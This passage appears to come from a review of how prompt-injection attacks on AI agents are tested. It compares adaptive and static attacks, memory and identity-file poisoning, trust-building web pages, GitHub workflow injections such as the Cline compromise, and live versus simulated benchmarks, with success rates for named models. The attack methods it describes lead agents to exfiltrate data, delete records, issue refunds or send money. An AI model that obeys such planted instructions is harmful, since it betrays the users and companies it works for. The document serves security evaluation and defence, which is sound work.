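The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 already trained to resist injection. Without Spotlighting, Meta-SecAlign's rate under static attacks was only 5%, so most of the apparent protection came from the training. On Gemini and ordinary Llama, neither defence performed well even under static attacks.

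The static test also hid a possible benefit of Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini. The ASR was 0% with or without a defence, so Spotlighting seemed to add nothing. Under the search, Spotlighting cut the ASR from 75% to 47%. This looks like an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences made the models no more robust. With 80 cases, the difference is too large for sampling error alone to explain, although the team notes that the search varies a lot from run to run.

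More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge, including all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29. Much of the human advantage came from the number of contestants. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the search. A scenario also counted as beaten after a single successful injection, although fewer than 1% of the injections that contestants submitted against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting worked.

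### Real injections, revised up to 64 times

Whereas Nasr and colleagues started from a benchmark's attacks, Chen and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity and Purdue University, started mainly from injections that people had planted on real websites. Chen's team rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy, kept the injections unchanged, and gave seven agents 1,024 tasks on such pages inside a sandbox.

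The agent first encountered the original injection. If the attack failed, one language model reviewed what had gone wrong and another revised the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The attacker could change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

| Agent's model | Original injection | State-changing goals (64 attempts) | Answer-only goals (64 attempts) | All goals (64 attempts) |
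|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The table splits the 64-attempt results by the attacker's goal. An answer-only goal required the agent to give the user the answer the attacker wanted, while a state-changing goal required it to alter something in the sandbox, such as a file. The published rates imply that roughly 70% of the goals were answer-only, so the overall rates mostly reflect manipulated answers. Sonnet 5 failed on 7.90% of state-changing goals, about a quarter of its overall rate. Kimi K2 failed at similar rates on both types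 of goal.

The rates for the original injections may understate what real attackers can do. Chen and colleagues found their real-world injections with a classifier and a set of text patterns, so they missed any that escaped both, which are the kind one would expect a skilled attacker to write.

### Adaptation or repetition

In this comparison, the original injection had one try and the adaptive attacker had 64. Agents don't behave identically on every run, so repeating the original would also have produced more successes. Chen and colleagues didn't test repetition alone, so the gap between the two success rates reflects both revising the injection and trying again.

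The results for Flash-Lite make it possible to partly separate the effect of revising an injection from the effect of repeating it. Even if every task had the same independent chance of success, repeating an injection that works 4.00% of the time would succeed on only about 28% of tasks within eight attempts. The adaptive attack reached 78.91% in eight, so revision must have helped a great deal. For GPT-5.5, under the same generous assumption, repetition alone would succeed on at most 27% of tasks within 64 attempts, compared with the observed 65.23%.

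For Sonnet 5 the ceiling is 73%, more than twice the adaptive attack's success rate. Repetition would almost certainly fall far short of that ceiling, because the same injection will fail every time on some tasks. But the published figures don't rule out that repetition alone would have done as well as revision against this model.

Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne, ran the missing comparison on a smaller scale. They object that earlier benchmarks replay the same injections on every run, so their attacker writes a new one for each scenario. In 96 scenarios against Claude Haiku 4.5, an injection tried once succeeded 55.2% of the time. Trying it three times unchanged raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, to 68.8%, and revising it between tries added another 8.3 points, for a rate of 77.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from revision runs from a loss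 of 4 points to a gain of 21, so that gain could be due to chance.

This doesn't show that revision contributes little in general. Dingeto and Leeney's first injection was already tailored to the scenario, while Chen and colleagues' attacker usually began with text someone else had written for another purpose. An attacker who starts with a poor injection has more to gain by rewriting it, and three tries leave less room for improvement than 64.

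The private scenarios also have a selection problem, because the team kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku 4.5. Across eight models, attacks succeeded in 32% to 81% of the 215 scenarios, with up to five attempts each. The team treats these rates as upper bounds because of the filter and relies instead on the ranking of the models, but the filter affects the ranking too. Some of the gap between Haiku 4.5, at 79.5%, and Sonnet 4.6, at 32.1%, must come from choosing scenarios in which Haiku was known to fail.

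### User tasks that are too simple

A benchmark's user tasks can make a defence look better than it is, just as its attacks can. Li and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing the results of its first actions. A defence can therefore make the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything an attacker might have written, so that most injections fail and the agent still completes most of its work. CaMeL, a well-known defence of this type, turns the user's request into a program and runs only that program.

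All 60 user tasks in AgentDyn require replanning. They take an average of 7.1 steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to enter a code it has just emailed. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed no user tasks either. PIGuard, a filter, had trouble distinguishing helpful instructions from malicious ones. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 53% to 10%. Few companies would keep such a defence switched on, so most would get no protection from it despite its low ASR.

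Meta-SecAlign did better, completing 55% of the tasks, but its attack success rate was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. The attack took the same standard form in both tests, with no adaptation to the defence, so the increase came from the new tasks and attacker goals.

Li and colleagues' main test is static, and they acknowledge that its attacks are weak against the latest models. They also wrote some adaptive attacks by hand, which succeeded in 2.1% of cases against GPT-5 Mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo. The tasks differed, but a gap this large suggests that the strength of the attacks mattered too. A claim that a defence survived "adaptive attacks" means little unless the tester reports how many tries the attacker had and what feedback it received.

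Defences that restrict what the agent can do have been tested less against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that researchers still judge such defences mostly on fixed attack sets, and that the field has no standard independent test with an adaptive attacker.

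Early results are encouraging for security but poor for usefulness. Progent, which controls the tools an agent may call, withstood Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker on GPT-4o-mini. But on AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o and Progent completed only 7% of user tasks. *MetaPI* (2026), which tested defences with adaptive attacks on a wider range of tasks, found none that was strong on both security and usefulness.

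### How much effort to assume

Few real attackers will make hundreds of attempts on one agent while reading its replies. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injection, claims robustness only against static attacks. It treats adaptation as an extra power for the attacker, and robustness against it as a separate question. Chen and colleagues' collection partly supports this position. The original injections worked at most 4% of the time, while an adaptive attacker reached 95% against Kimi K2. The lower figure is probably a better starting point for forecasting this year's losses.

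Nasr and colleagues, who follow Kerckhoffs's principle, reply that a defence must be judged against the strongest possible attacker. They argue that a defence isn't secure in the way a good cipher is if someone can defeat it with a day on a cluster of graphics processors. A practical reason to agree is that once a skilled person finds an injection that beats a popular defence, unskilled people can replay it.

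These attacks also take limited effort. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and defence. *AutoPI* (2026), another automated attack, needed 51 hours of graphics-processor time for the whole of AgentDojo, or about $150 if a processor costs $3 an hour to rent.

Attackers can get computing power more easily than feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search had access to the agent's output and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. Ma and colleagues tested an attacker who doesn't know which defence the agent uses or what the user has asked for, and learns only how often an injection succeeds, as someone diverting payments to their own account would. Static attacks never got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Nasr and colleagues' better-informed search had success rates of 49%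 to 71% against PIGuard on four other models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that black-box attackers had success rates of up to 50.0% on Qwen3-4B against defences that had done well against AgentDojo's built-in static attacks.

*RAISED* reports an adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attacking model got no useful feedback to learn from. The paper rightly does not present the attack's failure as a sign of robustness.

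The value of a defence can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Chen and colleagues trained a filter on their collection and used it to protect Flash-Lite. The filter cut the ASR of the original injections by two-thirds, from 4.00% to 1.37%. It cut the adaptive attacker's success rate within eight attempts by about a quarter, from 78.91% to 60.35%, and within 64 attempts by only a tenth, from 93.55% to 84.18%. When there was no attack, the filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%. A company would have to weigh that loss against protection that works mainly against attackers who try once or twice.

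## Testing one turn or one session: attacks that work through memory and trust

Nasr and colleagues' attacker had up to 800 tries at an AgentDojo case, but each try had to work before the agent finished the user's task. Some attacks take longer. A website can help an agent with several steps of its work before asking for something harmful, and a false note in an agent's memory may have no effect until the user makes a particular request weeks later. A test that ends too early counts both attacks as failures.

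### Help first, then harm

In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) put a harmless request, such as a simple sum, before each of InjecAgent's harmful requests and let the agent continue for several steps. Against GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate rose from 9.3% to an average of 54.1% across eight kinds of harmless request. A tester who scored only the agent's next action, as InjecAgent does, might have seen the agent do the sum and recorded the attack as a failure.

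In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a slower version on coding agents working in 56 simulated company systems. The agent searches the web for help with a task such as reconciling invoices, and finds a site that the attacker runs. The site's first five pages give correct instructions, which the agent can check. The sixth asks for a harmful action that the user didn't request and the task doesn't require, such as sending company data to an outsider or deleting records. A program on the server checks whether the action took effect.

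The attack succeeded against OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, in 14 of the 56 systems (25.0%) when the site gave no help first, and in 48 (85.7%) after five helpful steps. For ZCode, an agent running GLM-5.3-Flash, successes rose from 21 (37.5%) to 38 (67.9%). Xu and colleagues also tried one and three helpful steps, and report that success increased with the number of steps. A test that began at the harmful page would therefore have understated the success rate by a factor of 3.4 for Codex and 1.8 for ZCode.

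These rates count an attack as successful if either of two tries worked, but the extra try can't account for Codex's increase. If the tries are independent, its two-try rates of 85.7% with help and 25.0% without imply average single-try rates of at least 62% and at most 25%. For ZCode, the single-try average is at least 43% with help and at most 37.5% without, so its increase on a single try could be quite small.

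The attack's success also depended on five persuasive features of the harmful page, such as official-looking branding. Removing any one of these features while keeping all five helpful steps cut the success rate against Codex to between 12.5% and 29.0%, about what the complete page had achieved with no helpful steps.

Xu and colleagues describe the agents' behaviour as "trust-like" and don't claim to know what happens inside the model. The agent may come to trust the site, or it may treat the harmful request as the next step in a task that five helpful steps have brought closer to completion. A test in which one site gives the help and a different site makes the request would separate the two explanations.

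The attack is also less likely to succeed outside the test, because the attacker has to know the company's workflow and guess what the agent will search for. In the main test, the agents searched a small private index. When the researchers put harmless versions of the help pages on the public web, ZCode found the right page in 46 of 56 cases and used it in 43. If the rest of the attack worked as well on the public web as in the private test, the success rate against ZCode would drop from 67.9% to roughly 52%.

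### Poisoning the files an agent keeps

Many agents now keep notes between sessions, so the headphone seller's planted review no longer has to cause a purchase immediately. It could get the agent to note that the user prefers the seller's brand, which might lead to a sale next month.

OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that runs on its owner's computer, keeps three kinds of files between sessions. Its memory file holds facts and preferences, its identity files describe the owner and the agent's rules, and its skills are add-ons that can contain written instructions and code. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) attacked all three on a live copy connected to real services. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing out the owner's passport scan or refunding customers without review.

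Each attack has two phases. In phase 1, the researchers try to get poisoned content into the files and compare the files before and after. In phase 2, usually in a new session, they send a request that makes the content relevant and check whether the agent causes the harm. For example, the agent might first save a false note that the owner regularly issues refunds in bulk. When the owner later asks for the usual refunds, the agent pays them without asking for confirmation.

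A tester who stopped after phase 1 and looked for improper refunds would find none, while one who counted saved notes as successful attacks would report a success rate of 75% to 100% for the memory file, depending on the model.

Wang and colleagues measured phase 2 separately by putting the poisoned content into the files before the session began. This fixes the phase 1 success rate at 100%, so even a model that usually rejects the content receives the later request with the content in place. The resulting rate is the chance of harm once phase 1 has succeeded. The table gives the results for the identity files, including the product of the two phases' rates, calculated from the published figures.

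| Model | Phase 1: content accepted | Phase 2: harm after preloading | Product | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 33.1% |

For Opus 4.6, the preloaded rate is almost twice the end-to-end rate. Multiplying it by the phase 1 rate removes most of the error, but the product is still 7 points too high for Opus and 10 too high for GPT-5.4. The product is also too high for the memory file, at 60% for Opus, while the published averages imply a measured rate of about 48%. Some of this gap is variation between runs. Another possible reason is that the agent writes a weaker version of the content into its files than the researchers did.

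Skills are a special case because Wang and colleagues assume that the user has already installed the malicious one. This sets the phase 1 success rate to 100% even in the end-to-end test, and leaves out the step of persuading someone to install the skill. Once installed, a skill with harmful written instructions succeeded against Opus 4.6 only 3.3% of the time, but a skill with harmful code succeeded every time because the agent ran the code without reading it.

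The phase 1 rates for the other files are probably too high for indirect prompt injection, because the researchers sent the poisoned content as chat messages, which gave the agent reason to think it came from the owner. The same content on a web page might succeed less often. Phase 2 also favors the attacker, because it assumes that the owner will eventually make a request that fits the planted content. Some of those requests were risky even with nothing planted, leading to harm in 10.0% of cases for Opus 4.6 and 36.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

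A short test can also make a defence look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues told the agent to propose any lasting change to its memory or identity files and wait for the owner's approval. The share of attacks that changed the files fell from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but the share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. They conclude that the agent can't tell good updates from bad ones, but an agent that correctly waits for approval will also save nothing until someone answers. If the test ended there, as it seems to have done, the researchers counted requests for approval as blocked updates, even though an owner could have approved each one in a few seconds.

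### Three rates and their product

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, used a more realistic form of delivery. The attacker plants text in a document that the user asks an assistant about, and the assistant stores a false memory about the user. In a later session without the document, the memory system has to select that memory, and the model has to act on it:

end-to-end rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × usage rate

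The retrieval rate covers only memories that the assistant stored, and the usage rate covers only those that the system then retrieved. For their main results, Pulipaka and colleagues tested the stages separately, partly because some models stored too few false memories to leave much to study in the later stages. They also calculated end-to-end rates from the stored memories.

These are the results for GPT-5.5 when the false memory was meant to change what an agent did with its tools, and a second language model chose which memories to retrieve:

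| Later request | Injection | Retrieval | Usage | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the memory | 79.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% | 65.0% |
| Unrelated to the memory | 85.0% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 2.0% |

The first row covers 100 cases. The assistant stored 79 of the false memories, the system retrieved 78 of those, and the agent acted on 65. The success rate of any single step would have overstated the risk from the whole attack. The retrieval rate alone, 78 of 79, would have made the attack look almost certain to succeed.

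In the second row, the assistant stored 85 memories, the system retrieved 17 and the agent acted on two. A tester who measured only injection would have overstated the end-to-end rate more than fortyfold and ranked these cases as slightly more dangerous than the related ones. The usage rate can be just as misleading. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 100% on related requests, but only three of the 100 attacks reached the stage where usage is measured, so the end-to-end rate was 3.0%.

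As with the four factors, combining rates from different cases can make the product inaccurate. For another type of memory system, which retrieves whatever is most similar to the request, Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval but took the usage rate from the selective system in the table. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on unrelated requests, this gave 66.0% × 100% × 41.7% = 27.5%. But the 41.7% came from only 12 memories, which that system had selected as relevant, and an agent is most likely to act on relevant memories. When the researchers showed the agent every stored memory, it acted on only 10.6% of the false ones, which gives an end-to-end rate of 7.0%. The 27.5% is therefore probably several times too high.

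Some agents skip the retrieval stage. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes Hermes, an agent that copies its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of every session, so its retrieval rate is effectively 100% whatever the user asks for.

### More stages, more chances

A test that ends after a single session can underestimate an attack's success rate, because a malicious memory, once stored, can affect the agent in each new session. Skipping stages of the attack has the opposite effect and makes the measured rate too high.

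Suppose 5% of a user's later sessions are related to the false memory. At the rates for GPT-5.5, the attack would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in any one later session, and about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 sessions if the sessions were independent. The real figure for 20 sessions would probably be lower, as with repeated tries of a single injection.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured the effect of repetition directly. They strung AgentDojo tasks together into runs of 3 to 60 sessions, planted one instruction during the first, and watched what the agent did in the rest. They compared five memory systems. The results for one of these, Graphiti, show that a one-session test can be wrong in either direction:

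| Model | Attack succeeded in the first session | Attack succeeded in at least one later session |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.5% | 2.2% |

Both models received the same injections, which Yang and colleagues had optimised to work in later sessions against GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna's large gap partly results from that optimisation, since ordinary injections succeeded about equally often in the first session (23.1%) and later (24.7%), but an attacker could optimise injections in the same way. Against GPT-5.4-mini, a one-session test would have measured the immediate danger correctly but overstated the danger in later sessions more than twentyfold.

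Starting each run with an empty memory inflated the share of later tasks that the planted instruction affected. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, that share fell in all five systems. In Letta, it fell from roughly 15% to zero. In Memora, the attack still succeeded in 5.3% of later tasks, and because each run had multiple later tasks, 45% of runs had at least one success. That is lower than the roughly 59% expected if every later task had the same independent chance of success.

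Planted instructions can also spread, because an agent that follows one may save a record of what it did, and that record can carry the instruction into later sessions. In a system called A-MEM, the retrieved memories included such copies in 63% of the cases where an optimised injection resurfaced. Deleting the original note might not stop the attack, and a tester who tracked only that note would miss part of it.

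The harm from the extra chances depends on the attacker's goal. When Letta's memory started empty and all the tasks were of one kind, the attack succeeded in 46% of later tasks and at least once in 51% of runs, so it evidently failed completely in about half the runs and worked almost every time in the others. That pattern suits an attacker who wants a small payment from every invoice. An attacker who plans to empty a bank account needs only one success, so Memora, where the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, would be nearly as useful a target as Letta.

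## Simulating the surrounding software: GitHub workflows and a live assistant

AgentDojo and InjecAgent only simulate the software around the agent. Real software can block an attack that works in a simulation, or give the attacker an opportunity that the simulation lacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies simulated tools as the most common limitation in tests of attacks on agents, found in nine studies.

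Some of the best evidence on the size of this problem comes from GitHub, a code-sharing site much like GitLab. Project owners there can set up workflows, which are automatic jobs that run on a temporary computer when something happens in the project. Many of these jobs now include AI agents, which sort bug reports and requests (issues) or review proposed changes to the code (pull requests). *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) counted about 30,300 workflow files that used Anthropic's agent in September 2026, and about 3,800 that used OpenAI's or Google's. Strangers can write issues and pull requests, so they can try to instruct these agents.

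### Four barriers to an attack

An attacker who plants instructions in an issue succeeds only if four conditions hold. The workflow must start when a stranger posts. The attacker's text must reach the model, and some workflows pass along only part of what people write. The model must follow the instructions. Finally, the agent must hold credentials that let it do real damage.

GitInject argues that most published attacks on these workflows fail in practice because of such barriers. It finds that most workflows don't start automatically for people outside the project, and that hardly any owners change this. The credential GitHub gives a workflow by default expires quickly and works only within that project. The paper has an interest in this argument because it presents its own framework as a better way to test attacks. It also bases its claim that most attacks fail on a few examples rather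 than a count.

One of their examples is a set of weaknesses that the security company Aikido announced in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* names four affected AI tools: Gemini CLI, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and GitHub AI Inference. The critics object that Aikido demonstrated an attack on only one of the four. According to CyberScoop, Aikido did give Google a proof of concept, and Google patched its own Gemini CLI project within four days.

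"One in four" describes only the published evidence. The share of attacks that would succeed may be higher, because an attack that nobody has demonstrated may still work. For Claude Code and Codex, whether an attack works may depend on each project's settings. CyberScoop reported that both tools require write permission by default, which a stranger wouldn't have, but that Aikido had published ways to override this requirement.

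### Finding weaknesses without attacking

The critics make a similar objection to a much larger study, *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 13,392 workflows with a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach an AI model and then affect what the agent or a later script does. The program flagged 519 cases. The team reviewed these by hand and judged 496 exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported before. But the team relied on workflow files and did not attack live projects, and the critics expect most of the attacks to fail.

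Wang and colleagues did account for some of the barriers. Their program checks who can start each workflow, and without this check it would have flagged 881 cases. They also prioritised 187 of the new cases for disclosure. Project maintainers sent 26 responses, and in 24 of those cases they accepted the report or fixed the problem. This is decent evidence that the weaknesses are real, but maintainers may accept a sensible fix without checking that the attack works, and those who thought a report was wrong may not have replied.

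The program ignores the third barrier and assumes that once a stranger's text reaches the model, the attacker can influence the model's output. This assumption is more reasonable here than for most agents, because 79% of the confirmed cases use a tool that only sends text to a model and returns the answer. A later script acts on that answer. The attacker may only need to change a summary or a label, which is probably easier than persuading an agent to steal a password.

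The number of vulnerable workflows is also a poor measure of the likely losses. Of the 519 flagged workflows, 93 were copied from the same faulty version of an official GitHub template. The team gave priority to projects that had at least one star (a mark of approval from a GitHub user) or had run a workflow successfully. The other 156 new cases were apparently in projects with neither, so attacking them might harm nobody.

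The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. The 496 cases are under 4% of the workflows in the study, which fits the critics' observation that few owners let strangers start an agent. The true share could be higher, because the program looks for text that a workflow inserts into the prompt and could miss agents that fetch issues themselves. To estimate how many of the 496 attacks work, someone would have to run a random sample of them on private copies of the projects.

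An attack tested only on a copy of a project can also work on the original. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed a flaw in the agent that sorted issues for Cline, a popular coding tool. Khan had tested the attack on a mirror of the project, according to a statement in the AI Incident Database. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that eight days after the disclosure, someone used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. For eight hours, that version installed another AI agent on the computers of developers who updated. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

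The fourth barrier failed to protect Cline. The workflow that sorted issues didn't have the credentials for publishing releases, but the programmer Simon Willison explains that it shared infrastructure with the rest of the project, which gave the attacker another way to reach those credentials. A tester who checked only the agent's own permissions would have underestimated the damage.

### The same attacks on GitHub and in simulators

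GitInject tests attacks using the real GitHub service. It creates a temporary project, installs a workflow, submits the attacker's content and lets GitHub run the workflow. It then checks what happened and deletes the project. The attacker can do only what any outsider can, such as opening a pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues compared these live results with those from three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. They tested 69 combinations of attack, model and user request in all four settings.

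| Test | Attacks scored as successful | Real successes missed | Real failures scored as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live GitHub | 14 (20%) | – | – |
| AgentDojo | 12 (17%) | 10 of 14 | 8 of 55 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 of 14 | 0 of 55 |

AgentDojo's overall success rate was close to GitHub's, but only four of the 12 attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo also succeeded on GitHub. The rates were close because AgentDojo's false successes and missed successes nearly cancelled out. It would have given a fairly good estimate of the average risk by luck, but anyone who used it to decide what to fix would have missed most of the real problems. InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with GitHub more often than AgentDojo did (80% against 74%), but only because most attacks failed on GitHub and all of them failed in these two simulators.

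The simulators missed attacks because they don't reproduce some of what a real workflow leaves on its temporary computer, including credentials. When the agent obeyed the attacker and looked for a credential, the simulated computer returned nothing, and the test recorded a failed attack. The simulators raised false alarms because they lack protections that real GitHub workflows have, such as a sandbox that hides some secrets from the agent and rules that block connections to outside servers.

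These error rates depend largely on the mix of tasks, so they don't show how often simulators are wrong in general. Of the ten tasks in the comparison, Isbarov and colleagues chose six because they depended on features of a live workflow that the simulators lacked, and two because GitHub's protections would block them. Only the remaining two were controls on which the simulators and GitHub should agree. The comparison does show that both kinds of error happen. Isbarov and colleagues note that none of the three simulators was designed for GitHub workflows, and that adding the missing features would narrow the gap.

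A workflow can still be vulnerable when a simulator raises a false alarm about one attack. The team first tried three simpler ways of stealing one credential, and GitHub's protections stopped them all, but a later attempt got around those protections. A real attacker could do the same, so a simulator that wrongly predicts success for the first attempt may still correctly indicate that the credential is at risk.

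### Who starts the workflow, and where the text arrives

Even a live test can produce the wrong result if the tester uses the wrong account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested an attack that would attach a project's official release label to unreviewed code. It worked in all five runs from the project owner's account, but the workflow never started when the team tried it from an outsider's account, so they dropped the attack from their results.

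GitInject's other results still assume that the attacker gets past the first barrier, because the team studied only workflows that run without a maintainer's approval. They believe that few owners choose this setting. They also changed the event that starts Google's workflow, because the default would have withheld some secrets from outsiders' pull requests. Google's documentation includes a security warning about the event they used instead. The results describe projects with fairly permissive settings.

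In those projects, 15 of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow succeeded against at least one model. Four of the 15 only ran up the owner's AI bill, by about $1.11 per pull request in the case the team measured. The other successes depended heavily on how the attacker's text reached the model. Instructions in an issue or pull request worked in 4 of 30 tests across nine models, and never against the newest model from each provider. This supports the view that many of the published attacks, which used the same route, no longer work.

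The agents also read configuration files, in which a project's owner tells them how to behave. An outsider can include such a file in a pull request, and some workflows load it as if the owner had written it. These attacks succeeded in 14 of 18 tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, did not. Wang and colleagues' program tracks text from issues, comments and similar fields, so it does not cover this route.

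The team also moved two attacks on Claude Code to GitLab and to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The configuration-file versions succeeded in every run on all three platforms. When the attacker put the same request to steal a credential in a pull request's description, the attack failed in all five runs on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face. The team suspects that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the owner's instructions from other people's text, but didn't check.

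Five runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. The team calculates that an attack that fails all five times could still have a true success rate of 43%, and one that succeeds all five times could have a rate as low as 57%. But a change from no successes to five is hard to attribute to chance, and is good evidence that the surrounding software can determine whether an attack works.

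### A personal assistant with real accounts

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the personal agent whose memory files other researchers had poisoned. The agent ran on a rented server with a live browser, test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The user's private files were invented. Each of the 169 attacks had one of five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox, turning off the firewall or sending money to the attacker.

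LivePI counts an attack as successful only if the planted content affected what the agent did and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. This rule excludes accidents like the one in Saban's audit, where an agent's incompetence was mistaken for a successful attack. A language model judged each run, and the team also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

The judge's instructions were looser than the rule. The judge could mark an attack as successful if the agent merely took concrete steps towards the goal, and had to answer separately whether the agent had achieved the goal. If the published rates use only the first answer, they include some unfinished attacks.

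| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | 29.6% |

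The group-chat attacks worked every time, whichever model the agent used. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's code, which labels messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user, so a stranger in the group could give the agent orders much as its owner would. The code labels emails and web pages as tool output instead, which gives the model some reason to distrust them.

Most of the measured risk to Claude Opus 4.6 came from this one design choice, and a simulator that labelled every outside message correctly would have missed it. The published rates imply 18 successful attacks on that model, 15 of them through group chats. If OpenClaw's developers fixed the labels and the group-chat attacks then failed, the overall attack success rate would fall from 10.7% to 1.8% with no change to the model.

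The code-repository attacks can work without persuading the model to do anything obviously harmful, because the malicious code runs when the agent installs or uses the package, as with the OpenClaw skills that hid harmful code. The rates come from only four cases, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

Other features of the test probably raised the rates. The team chose ten of 77 attack templates after pilot runs. In the local-document cases, the user tells the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that includes the attacker's instruction, so obeying it is close to what the user asked for. The team tried each case only once per model.

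LivePI shows what a tester can find by using the real assistant, including a flaw nobody would have known to put in a simulator. It can't show how much a simulation would have distorted the results, because Zhao and colleagues didn't run the same attacks in one. GitInject's comparison is better evidence on that question, although its tasks made disagreement between simulated and real results more likely.

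### The case for large simulations

Live tests are slow, and they limit how much harm a tester can risk. LivePI's attacker, for example, tried to steal only a tiny amount of cryptocurrency. Testers wouldn't repeat an attack 1,000 times to measure its success rate precisely if each success could empty a real company's accounts.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replicates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. A tester can reset a replica to the same state before each attack, run many copies at once and undo any damage. Programs check the final state, such as whether a payment went through. The benchmark has 6,682 tasks. In 1,998 of them, a third party tries to hijack an innocent user's agent.

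*SafeSearch* (2025), which tests AI search agents, gives further reasons to use simulation. A tester who looks for malicious pages on the live web may not find any, and would then learn little about how the agent responds to them. Search results also change over time, so agents tested on different days may not face the same test.

On DTap, the third-party attacks succeeded between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time, depending on the agent. Because the benchmark is large and its attacks are fixed, some comparisons are easier than in a live test. For example, when Chen and colleagues kept GPT-5.2 as the model but replaced OpenAI's agent software with OpenClaw, the success rate fell from 46.7% to 35.6%. A simulation can therefore measure the effect of some of the surrounding software, as long as it runs the real agent and simulates only the services the agent uses.

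These rates don't estimate how often planted content succeeds in ordinary use. The benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on another agent, which used GPT-5.1. Some attacks also tampered with the agent's tools or skills, which requires more control than posting a review or sending an email. Across the benchmark, 63.4% of the attacks that tampered only with tools succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro on Google's agent software, compared with 26.7% of those that only planted content in the replica services.

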